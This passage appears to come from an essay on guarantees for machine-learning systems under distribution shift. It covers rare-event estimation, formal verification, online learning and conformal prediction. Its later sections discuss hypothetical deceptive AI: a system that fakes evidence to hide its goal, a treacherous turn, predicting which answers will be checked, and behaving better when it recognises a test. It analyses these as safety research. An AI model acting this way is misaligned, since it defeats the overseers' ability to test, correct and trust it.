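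ARC compares explanations by adding up, in bits, how much each one leaves to coincidence. Its example is a logic circuit that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of eight yes-or-no inputs.

- With no explanation, each of the 256 results is a coin toss that happened to come out "true", for a total of 256 bits.
- The last gate is an OR, which gives "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs. Noticing this costs one bit and leaves about 106 bits of coincidence.
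- One half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the other half, so one of the two is always true. Describing that pattern takes 23 bits and leaves no coincidence.

The total measures how well an explanation accounts for what people have already observed. It can't rule out further structure, though in this example the circuit's designer knew there was none.

Since 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has held its methods to a more practical standard, set out in *Competing with sampling*. The aim is to estimate a network's average behaviour from its structure at least as accurately as running it on random inputs for the same time would. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with probability one in a million. Observing it directly would take about $10^{18}$ trials, but someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each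 from about a million trials and multiply the results.

ARC conjectures that a suitable explanation exists for every network and is at most roughly as long as the network itself. An algorithm would use these explanations, and ARC doesn't expect people to understand them, so this kind of assurance wouldn't help a doctor who wants to see how the model works.

### Failures too rare to sample

Rare failures matter under distribution shift because a shift can make them much more common. If a network fails on one input in a billion and a shift makes the inputs that trigger the failure a million times more frequent, the network will fail on one in a thousand. The density-ratio bound allows the same calculation in advance if someone can establish the failure rate before the shift. By the rule of three, that would take three billion trials without a failure.

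Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate such figures with less computation. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of code. For each kind of text, they chose tokens that the model ranks first with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true probabilities by running each model about four billion times, then allowed each method about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these events.

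*Importance sampling* draws inputs that are more likely to trigger the event and corrects for the oversampling with importance weights. It needs to find some triggering inputs, while *activation extrapolation* doesn't. One version of activation extrapolation records the network's internal activity on 65,000 inputs, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and treats the parts as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part then gives about four billion artificial records.

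Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because some triggers are practically impossible to find. Their example is a network that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen code, but anyone can estimate the code's probability by treating the output as random. Filan's example uses a similar trigger, the factors of RSA-2048.

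The experiments are very different from the failures that worry people. The tokens in each input were independent, and the rare event was a single token, which a developer could block. Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's raw estimates using the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would have these probabilities in practice.

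Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If one in ten of the remaining records passes the threshold at each stage, nine stages reach an event with a probability of one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method did better than the best earlier extrapolation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized far more, the earlier method could do better, because it tends to overestimate. Neither method gives an error bound, because neither guarantees that its estimate won't be too low.

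### Estimates without running the network

In the two-neuron example, suppose lactate averages 3 and the pulse measure averages 0.5. The units then average 3.5 and 2.5, so the average score is 1. This calculation resembles interval bounds but carries averages through the network instead of ranges, and it needs no sample of patients. To estimate how widely the scores vary, it would also have to account for a high lactate raising both units together.

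*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea to networks with many units per layer. The algorithm tracks averages, variances and more complicated ways that units vary together from layer to layer. For networks with 256 units per layer and four hidden layers, it matched the accuracy of sampling with roughly a tenth to a hundredth of the arithmetic. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

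The advantage was larger for rare events. The algorithm estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 percent, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 sample runs. That many runs would almost never produce an event that rare.

However, these networks were untrained, with random weights, and their inputs followed a standard bell curve. Training can create specific joint variations that the algorithm doesn't track. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction and predicts that the next step, updating the explanation as the network trains, will be much harder. The method also needs a formula for the input distribution. A hospital has patient records rather than a formula, and it doesn't know the new hospital's distribution.

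If the method worked for trained networks, developers could train a model to lower its estimated probability of a dangerous output, even one that never occurred in training. Wu and colleagues think this could make models safer under shifts that make such outputs more common. In their small demonstration, training on these estimates worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

### What a proof has to be about

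A proof about a network needs a precise statement to prove, such as "the score never falls below −1.5." "No patient comes to harm" is too imprecise to prove without a formal definition of harm and a formal account of how the network's outputs lead to it, a difficulty called the *specification problem*.

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to face the problem directly. In their framework, an AI system is "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm, that depends on three components:

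- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which states what must not happen;
- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world that the model describes.

The world model should include all the system's future effects that matter for safety, but it needn't describe everything. Where possible, it should be conservative, allowing for more outcomes than can really occur.

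For the asthma rule from the pneumonia records, a world model that includes the effect of intensive care lets a verifier show that sending asthma patients home is dangerous. But if the modellers took the low death rate at face value, the verifier would approve the policy with a proof in which every step was correct. The guarantee still depends on the assumption that the world stays the same, which is now built into the world model instead of the training data.

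This can be an improvement, since doctors can read and criticise a written world model in a way they can't criticise a dataset. The model can also allow for some shifts, for instance by letting the risk at each lactate reading vary by five percentage points between hospitals, but no proof shows that five points is enough. A model that allowed for every possible world would include the one in which yellow pixels reverse the right answer, and no useful guarantee holds there. The approach is most convincing where people wrote the rules of the world themselves, as in board games and formal mathematics.

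Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who likes formal verification and favours a mix of approaches, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that many papers substantially over-claim. The criticism is fair whenever a paper presents a proof about a world model as a proof about the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* explicitly defines its guarantee relative to the world model, but the framework's name omits this qualification.

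### Whether to aim for the worst case

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, argued in 2018 that good average performance on the training distribution isn't enough for powerful AI systems, because a single failure on an unfamiliar input could do irreversible damage. He wanted to prevent *malign* failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to do something harmful, rather than every mistake caused by incompetence. He hoped that an overseer more capable than the system could recognise malign failures, and he discussed preventing them through an adversary that searches for inputs that cause them, formal verification, and inspection of the system's internals.

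Rohin Shah thought that these methods would remove some failures but not provide guarantees. For a guarantee, an adversary would have to find every kind of failure, and even if it did, nobody would have a strong argument that it had. Shah also thought the specification problem ruled out verification unless other methods could help.

Christiano had anticipated the point about specification. He suggested using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the specification and proving that a fast system never does anything the slow model would classify as catastrophic. Shah replied that a proof would require running the slow model far more often than training does, and somehow extending its judgements to all possible inputs. Christiano answered that the overhead might be modest if the property is easy to satisfy compared with the task the system is learning, and Shah agreed that his own objection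 was not a clear obstacle.

The two-neuron example supports Christiano. The true minimum score was 0 and the hospital needed only −1.5, so a crude method succeeded after one split. If the hospital had asked for a proof that the score never falls below −0.01, interval bounds would have needed 200 slices of the lactate range. The slack reduces the computation needed for a proof, but it doesn't show that the slow model's judgements are right on unfamiliar inputs.

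Christiano's argument for inspection applies to failures that appear only under distribution shift. A system trained by small corrections becomes intelligent only through what it does on the training data, so a part that never runs on that data can't have become intelligent. A malign failure requires intelligence, so the machinery behind it must already be active during training. An inspector could look for it there, which would narrow the search considerably. Shah first took the argument to assume that systems generalise poorly, but withdrew that reading after Christiano explained it. His other objection still applies, because an inspector may see machinery that is active in training without recognising what it would do elsewhere.

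Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that an explanation of why a model's predictions are good in training would let him predict when a shift will make them worse, for example because the model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

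## Guarantees that assume no distribution, and systems that notice a change of context

*Online learning* needs neither the description of possible inputs that a formal proof requires nor the distribution that a held-out test draws cases from. A forecaster makes predictions one at a time and learns the right answer after each. The theorems hold for every possible sequence of answers, even one that an opponent chooses to cause mistakes. They assume no training distribution, so a shift can't violate their assumptions. They don't contradict the earlier impossibility results, because they guarantee something other than a low error rate.

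### The best of a billion advisers

In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt used horse races to explain guarantees that assume no distribution. Before each race, a bettor sees which horses other people have backed, then places a bet and finds out which horse won. A method can guarantee that the bettor does almost as well as the best of these people, even if there are a billion of them. No method can guarantee good bets, since perhaps none of these people knows anything about horses.

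A wrong bet counts as a loss of 1 and a right bet as 0. *Regret* is the bettor's total loss minus the total loss of the best single adviser, whom the bettor can identify only afterwards.

The obvious method, following whichever adviser has the best record so far, can fail badly. Suppose one adviser always backs horse A, another always backs horse B, and the two horses win alternately, starting with A. Each adviser is right half the time. Before every odd-numbered race the advisers are level, so the bettor guesses. Before every even-numbered race the first adviser is ahead, so the bettor backs horse A, and horse B wins. The bettor is right in only a quarter of the races on average.

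The *Hedge* algorithm of Freund and Schapire, a weighted-majority method, shifts its weight between experts more gradually. With equal starting weights, the version in *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) works as follows.

1. Give each of the $K$ advisers a weight of 1.
2. Before each race, choose an adviser at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and copy that adviser's bet.
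3. After the race, multiply each adviser's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is that adviser's loss and $\eta$ is a fixed learning rate.

With $\eta = 0.13$, a wrong bet cuts an adviser's weight by 12 percent. In the example with two horses, the bettor is now right in about 48 percent of races. For $T$ races and $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln K/T}$, the expected regret is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\ln K}.$$

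The proof follows the total weight of all the advisers.

1. If Hedge's expected loss in a race is $p$, the race multiplies the total weight by at most $e^{-\eta p+\eta^2/8}$. This is the same inequality as in the third step of the proof of Hoeffding's bound. Large losses therefore shrink the total quickly.
2. The total can't fall below the weight of the best adviser alone, which is $e^{-\eta L}$ if that adviser's losses add up to $L$.
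3. The total starts at $K$. Comparing the two limits shows that the regret is at most $\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}$, and the stated $\eta$ makes this as small as possible.

With a billion advisers and 10,000 races, the regret is at most 322, or about 0.03 per race. If the best adviser was wrong in 20 percent of races, the bettor can expect to be wrong in at most 23.2 percent. The number of advisers affects the bound only through its logarithm, so cutting a billion advisers to a million lowers the bound only to 263. A simpler analysis in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a bound twice as large, and *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that no algorithm can improve on the rate $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ in the worst case.

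The only probabilities in the proof come from the bettor's own random choices. The races may depend on one another and on earlier bets. However, whoever decides the winners must not be able to predict the bettor's current random choice, or they could make the chosen adviser wrong every time.

The advisers can be black-box models or plans for switching between them. Suppose a hospital has ten models and knows that it will replace its monitors at some point during the next 10,000 patients, but not when. Each adviser can be a plan to use one model up to a certain patient and another from then on. There are about 900,000 such plans, so Hedge's expected error rate is at most 2.6 percentage points above that of the best plan. This holds however the new monitors change the readings, as long as the hospital learns each patient's outcome before the next prediction.

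### What the bound leaves out

Most hospitals don't learn outcomes that fast. A hospital that sees 100 patients a day and waits 30 days for outcomes makes 3,000 predictions before it can correct the first.

Steinhardt acknowledges that the guarantee is possible because it measures error relative to the best model in the family. If the best of the billion advisers is wrong in 45 percent of races, the bettor may be wrong in 48 percent and still meet the bound. Regret also measures every adviser against the outcomes that occurred, which may differ from those that would have occurred if its advice had been followed. For example, a model that rates pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk will have an excellent record as long as those patients go to intensive care. If a hospital starts sending them home on the model's advice, Hedge will reduce the model's weight only after some of them have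 died.

The bound also grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. A bettor can survive 322 extra mistakes in 10,000 races, but if a single mistake can do as much harm as 1,000 ordinary ones, the limit on total regret rises to the equivalent of 322,000 ordinary mistakes. If a mistake can end the sequence, the forecaster has no later rounds to use what it has learned.

Steinhardt's essay drew two objections. One reader wanted a method that does well on average, since the real world isn't an adversary. Steinhardt asked which distribution the average was over, and any answer would require the kind of distributional assumption that online learning avoids. Stucchio, in *adversarial bandit is not statistics problem*, argued that a game against an all-knowing opponent belongs to game theory, because it contains no probability distribution to estimate. The theorem holds whichever field it belongs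 to, but Stucchio's point is useful because a regret bound gives no information about which outcomes are likely.

### Intervals that correct themselves

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, applied this kind of correction to conformal prediction. Instead of relying on exchangeability, as split conformal prediction does, the adaptive method widens its intervals after each miss and narrows them after each success. It does this by changing $\alpha_t$, the miss rate that it requests from the ordinary method at step $t$:

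$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\gamma$ is a step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed the true answer and 0 otherwise. Gibbs and Candès used $\gamma = 0.005$ in their experiments. With that step size and a target of 10 percent, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005, so it takes nine successes to offset one miss.

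For every possible sequence of data, after $T$ predictions,

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right| \;\le\; \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

The proof is short.

1. If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the interval contains every possible answer. It can't miss, so $\alpha_t$ doesn't fall any further. If $\alpha_t$ rises above one, the interval is empty and must miss, so $\alpha_t$ falls.
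2. So $\alpha_t$ always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$.
3. The change in $\alpha_t$ since the start is $\gamma$ times the difference between the intended and the actual number of misses. Since the change is limited, so is that difference.

In the example, the number of misses never differs from its target by more than 181. This guarantees coverage only to within about 18 percentage points of 90 percent after 1,000 predictions, but to within about 1.8 points after 10,000.

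Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks, which they measured by the square of each day's price change. They refitted a standard financial model every day to the previous 1,250 trading days. They displayed four stocks on which the ordinary intervals clearly failed, with coverage over two-year windows moving far from 90 percent. One was the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive intervals' coverage stayed about as close to 90 percent as the success rate of random draws with a 90 percent chance of success would, and these intervals did well on all 12 stocks.

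The theorem can also hold when the intervals are useless. Suppose a model becomes so bad that no finite interval around its predictions contains the right answer. After about 23 misses, $\alpha_t$ drops below zero and the method reports an interval that contains every possible value. Nine such intervals raise $\alpha_t$ back to its level before the last miss, and the next finite interval misses again. Coverage settles at 90 percent, although every finite interval is wrong.

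The bound also permits long runs of misses. Gibbs and Candès proved another result, about coverage over shorter periods. According to *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), that result assumed that the user knows the size of the shift, that the data come from a hidden Markov model (a process governed by unseen states), and that nobody refits the prediction model. The 2022 paper describes all three assumptions as unrealistic and proves a bound without them.

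Forcing the long-run average to be right makes individual intervals less accurate even when nothing shifts. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) studies a close variant that adjusts the threshold for the scores directly. With a fixed step size, that threshold moves after every observation, so the chance of covering the next answer keeps fluctuating even if the data are i.i.d. Some of this inaccuracy is unavoidable. If every interval had exactly a 10 percent chance of missing, the number of misses in a million predictions would typically differ from the target by about 300 through chance alone. A method that must stay within 181 of the target therefore has to make some intervals too wide or too narrow.

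Gui and colleagues found that if the permitted gap between actual and intended coverage shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$, a method can stay within that limit on every sequence and still do about as well on i.i.d. data as split conformal prediction. Their method uses ordinary conformal intervals and overrides them only when the number of misses is about to break the limit. If the permitted gap has to shrink faster, every method that stays within it does worse on i.i.d. data than split conformal prediction.

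### A good record without a forecast

Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, explain such theorems by showing how easily a forecaster can meet some of their guarantees. *Defensive forecasting*, which Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced in 2005, chooses each prediction to offset past errors. Suppose a forecaster predicts each day whether it will rain, and the test is whether the share of days with a rain forecast matches the share of rainy days. The forecaster predicts no rain on the first day and afterwards repeats the previous day's weather. After $T$ days, the two shares differ by at most $1/T$, whatever the weather. If rainy and dry days alternate, starting with rain, this forecaster passes the test despite being wrong every day.

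A similar trick produces prediction intervals with the right coverage. A hospital could predict that nine patients in ten will stay for "any length of time" and give the tenth an empty interval. Coverage would be exactly 90 percent, without using any information about the patients. Perdomo and Recht say that a guarantee this easy to meet has nothing to do with measuring uncertainty.

Harder tests rule out these tricks. Perdomo and Recht give a randomised method whose predictions have the right coverage in the long run within each of many groups, where a group can depend on the patient's record and on the prediction itself. Predictions of "any length of time" would form a group with 100 percent coverage, so the hospital's trick would fail. The outcome's distribution can change completely from one patient to the next, but the method assumes that each patient's outcome distribution has no sudden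 jumps. They also show that for probability forecasts with squared-error loss, total regret can stay below $\tfrac12\ln K$ however many rounds there are, which is about 10 for a billion advisers.

But they insist that none of this is evidence about the future. When someone uses a basketball player's past success rate to predict the next free throw, the calculation of the rate and the assumption that it will continue are "effectively independent". No statistic of the past throws can show whether the assumption is true. A regret bound concerns the calculation, since it limits the total loss over rounds whose answers are known. Even after 10,000 rounds, it gives no information on its own about round 10,001.

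A regret bound needs no assumption about the data's distribution while the forecaster keeps receiving the correct answers. If the data are i.i.d., it also gives a guarantee for new cases where no answers arrive. The forecaster can stop learning, pick one of its past prediction rules at random and apply it to those cases. On average over the random choices, the rule's expected loss exceeds the best adviser's by no more than the regret per round.

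### Steinhardt and Yudkowsky on an AI that changes its behaviour

Steinhardt made his argument about assumptions in defense of frequentist statistics, which judges methods by how well they perform across possible datasets. Bayesian statistics instead assigns a probability to every hypothesis before seeing the data (the *prior*) and updates it as data arrive.

1. Critics say that frequentist methods must assume either a correct model or i.i.d. data.
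2. Online learning is a frequentist method, and its regret bounds hold for every sequence of data.
3. So these methods need neither assumption. If at least one model in the family predicts well, the method will too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about risks from advanced AI since the early 2000s, replied that he had originally raised the objection against a different kind of guarantee, one based on an AI system's past good behaviour.

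1. A self-improving AI system turns out to have the goal of producing smiles. In every case so far, it has done so by making people happy.
2. Once it is intelligent enough, it works out that it should keep its programmers from discovering their mistake, and it fakes the evidence.
3. When it has the technology, it fills the universe with tiny smiling faces.
4. A guarantee based on its behaviour before that point would have given no warning.

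Yudkowsky doubted that any of Steinhardt's algorithms could handle this. As an alternative, he sketched a Bayesian system that learns what people value and asks its programmers when their wishes are ambiguous.

Steinhardt thought the scenario too vague to test any method, but he suggested adding a "query programmer" action to online learning, with a small fixed penalty such as 0.001. The system would ask whenever it was seriously uncertain and would gradually come to act without asking. He added that with no assumptions at all, "moving any speck of dust might cause the universe to explode". Even assuming that a computer program of limited length describes the world doesn't help, because for every such program there is another, not much longer, that behaves identically until the present decision and then penalizes that decision severely. A Bayesian would give the second program a low prior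 probability, but Steinhardt thought this did not solve the problem.

Steinhardt's original claim is correct as he stated it, but it doesn't cover Yudkowsky's case. It requires some model to predict well over the whole sequence, including the part that hasn't happened yet. The models "this system wants people to be happy" and "this system wants smiles" make the same predictions until the system becomes powerful, so they have the same regret until then, just as "cat" and "cat XOR yellow pixel" do before the first yellow pixel. Nobody would survive the first loss that distinguishes the two models of the system, so nobody could learn from it.

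Yudkowsky's example shows that a record of good behaviour can't support a guarantee here, but it doesn't show that Bayesian methods do better. Suppose someone starts with a 1 percent probability that the system wants smiles and a 99 percent probability that it wants people to be happy. Both hypotheses predict 10,000 days of good behaviour with certainty, so after those days the probabilities are still the 1 and 99 percent set by the prior. Steinhardt is right that every method needs an assumption at this point, and Yudkowsky's reply doesn't seem to dispute that.

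The two proposals are also more alike than the argument suggests, since both systems ask when they are unsure, much like the learners that may decline to predict. If each question carries a penalty of 0.001, a system should act without asking only if the probability of disaster times the size of the loss is below 0.001. For a loss of a million, that probability has to be below one in a billion. No feasible number of trials could establish such a figure directly, so it would have to come from the system's prior or its model of the world. The scheme also assumes that the system wants the answers, whereas the system in Yudkowsky's story would prefer that nobody raised the subject.

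Steinhardt also claimed that any agent intelligent enough to function at close to a human level would cope with a change of context. Another participant replied that such changes often catch people out. Even if Steinhardt's claim is true, the danger remains, because the system in the story understands its new situation perfectly well and uses it to pursue a goal that its programmers never intended.

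### Draws from another barrel

Writers on AI alignment use the terms *context change problem* and *context disaster* for cases where good behaviour during development fails to predict good outcomes once the system is more capable or has more freedom. They explain the statistics with two barrels. Random draws from barrel A support a guarantee about further draws from barrel A, but not about draws from barrel B. If the barrels are alike, the draws from A may still be evidence about B.

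The same argument could be made about electrons. Nobody can show by logic that electrons before 1 January 2017 and electrons after it come from the same distribution, yet physicists reasonably expect them to have the same mass. The argument about AI therefore needs specific reasons to think that the distributions differ, and its proponents offer several.

A more capable system has more options. In Yudkowsky's story, making people happy was the best way to produce smiles until the system could manufacture smiling faces. Its goal and its way of choosing actions stayed the same, but the best available action changed. Programmers who correct a system's goal each time they notice a bad result cover the options they know about, but a more capable system may find others.

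In principle, testers could discover this kind of failure by giving the system the new option in a safe setting. Testing is less likely to reveal a *treacherous turn*, in which the system foresees that people would correct it if it showed its real aims. Such a system behaves well during testing because people can still correct it then, and stops when they can't.

The philosopher John Danaher has set out the opposing view as the "safety test objection", which holds that rigorous tests in a restricted environment should show whether an AI system is safe before anyone releases it. He worried that if we reject this, no amount of evidence could rule out a treacherous turn. Yudkowsky accepts that conclusion for one kind of evidence, the short-term results of outward behaviour. In his example, someone promises to hand over a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a fraudster steal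 ten billion. Asking this person for five-dollar bills on Tuesday would not show whether they are honest, because a fraudster would pay too.

Yudkowsky allows for other evidence, such as a record of the system's internal reasoning that would capture its first intention to hide something. That evidence is subject to the difficulties of inspection described earlier. Danaher's worry is fair if someone treats the mere possibility of deception as proof of it, but the possibility is enough to object to a guarantee.

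### Checking at random

If test cases and real cases might come from different distributions, one remedy is to draw the test cases from real use. Paul Christiano had proposed a way to train models so that their new questions would, at least nominally, be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) with their training questions. In a discussion with Rohin Shah, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that training and deployment data are never truly i.i.d., because their different uses already distinguish them, and a deceptive model might act on that difference. He thought the real strength of Christiano's proposal was that people could check any answer, so they could choose at random which ones to check.

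Shah answered that this was already a standard argument in statistics. If people check a random sample of a system's answers in deployment, that sample is a test set that is i.i.d. with the remaining answers, so the usual theorem applies. He also thought that random checks had the same loopholes as i.i.d. data. A system could predict the random number generator and so know which answers people would check. Or it could forecast coronavirus cases honestly until someone factored RSA-2048, and then report a billion cases so that everyone stayed at home while it took over.

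Hubinger largely accepted the first point. He and Shah agreed that for safety, the checked answers have to resemble the answers in use, but the training data needn't resemble either. Training on similar data still matters for the quality of the answers. They continued to disagree about a further step, in which the system gives a justification and a person judges whether it is convincing. Shah objected that this step assumes whatever convinces a person is true.

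The timing of the random choice matters more than the discussion suggests, though Shah is right about the theorem. Suppose a system gives 100,000 answers, and people then use a physical source of randomness to pick 1,000 of them to check. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of wrong answers among the 1,000 is within 4.3 percentage points of the share among all 100,000, with 95 percent confidence. The system can't behave differently on the checked answers, because nothing distinguished them when it gave them. The random draw means that nobody has to assume the sample is representative, but the people checking do have to be able to recognise a wrong answer.

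The guarantee still concerns an average over answers the system has already given. The checkers have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one harmful answer if 300 of the 100,000 are harmful, but only a 1 percent chance if just one is. Random checks will probably miss a system that gives a harmful answer only at one decisive opportunity, and a check that catches it afterwards may come too late. Hubinger acknowledged that his proposal gives only average-case guarantees and that developers still need worst-case ones.

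### When a system can tell a test from real use

In the hospital examples, the shift was independent of the model. The new hospital had older patients whether or not the model could detect their age, and the model's mistakes were unrelated to the move. This independence fails for a system that can tell a test from real use, because its behaviour can depend on the features that differ between the two.

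Suppose a system misbehaves whenever it classifies an input as real use, which it does for 95 percent of real inputs and 10 percent of test inputs. Its failure rate is then 10 percent in tests and 95 percent in use. Inputs classified as real use are 9.5 times as common in use as in tests, so the density-ratio bound on the failure rate in use is 9.5 × 10 percent, or 95 percent. The bound is usually higher than the actual failure rate because it allows for a worst case that doesn't occur, but here the two are equal.

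Now suppose a more capable version mistakes only 0.1 percent of the tests for real use. Its failure rate in tests falls to 0.1 percent, while its failure rate in use stays at 95 percent. The ratio of the failure rate in use to the failure rate in tests has risen from 9.5 to 950, although the test cases and the users' requests are the same as before. Nobody can calculate this ratio by comparing the two sets of inputs, because it depends on which differences between them the system uses.

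Rosenfeld and Garg defended their bound partly on the grounds that nature doesn't choose the correct answers to make a particular model fail. That is reasonable for a sepsis model, but the argument is weaker if a system selects its behaviour according to whether it is being tested, because its failures will then occur outside the tests.

Researchers have begun to measure *evaluation awareness*, the extent to which a model recognises that it is being tested. They can count how often the model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that this rate rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent over one experimental training run.

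The figure shows that awareness can increase a great deal during training, but it comes from a single run, so it doesn't establish how often this happens. It may also understate recognition, since a model can respond to signs of a test without writing about them. And a model that writes "this may be a test" might write the same about some real requests, so researchers also need the corresponding figure for real use to tell how well the model separates the two.

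The figure alone also doesn't show that the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. If the model does, rising awareness can make it look safer than it is. Suppose it misbehaves in 1 percent of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of those it does. If it recognises 2 percent of tests, its measured failure rate is 0.98 percent. If it recognises 20.6 percent, the measured rate is 0.79 percent, about a fifth lower, even though the model acts the same as before when it suspects nothing. If it recognised 90 percent, the measured rate would be 0.1 percent.

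Testers can't solve this by discarding the cases in which the model mentions a test, because the remaining cases are no longer a random sample, and the model may recognise tests most easily when the opportunity to misbehave is most obvious. Replaying real users' requests would look more like ordinary use, but those requests seldom give a model the chance to do serious harm, and a scenario that does is likely to look staged.
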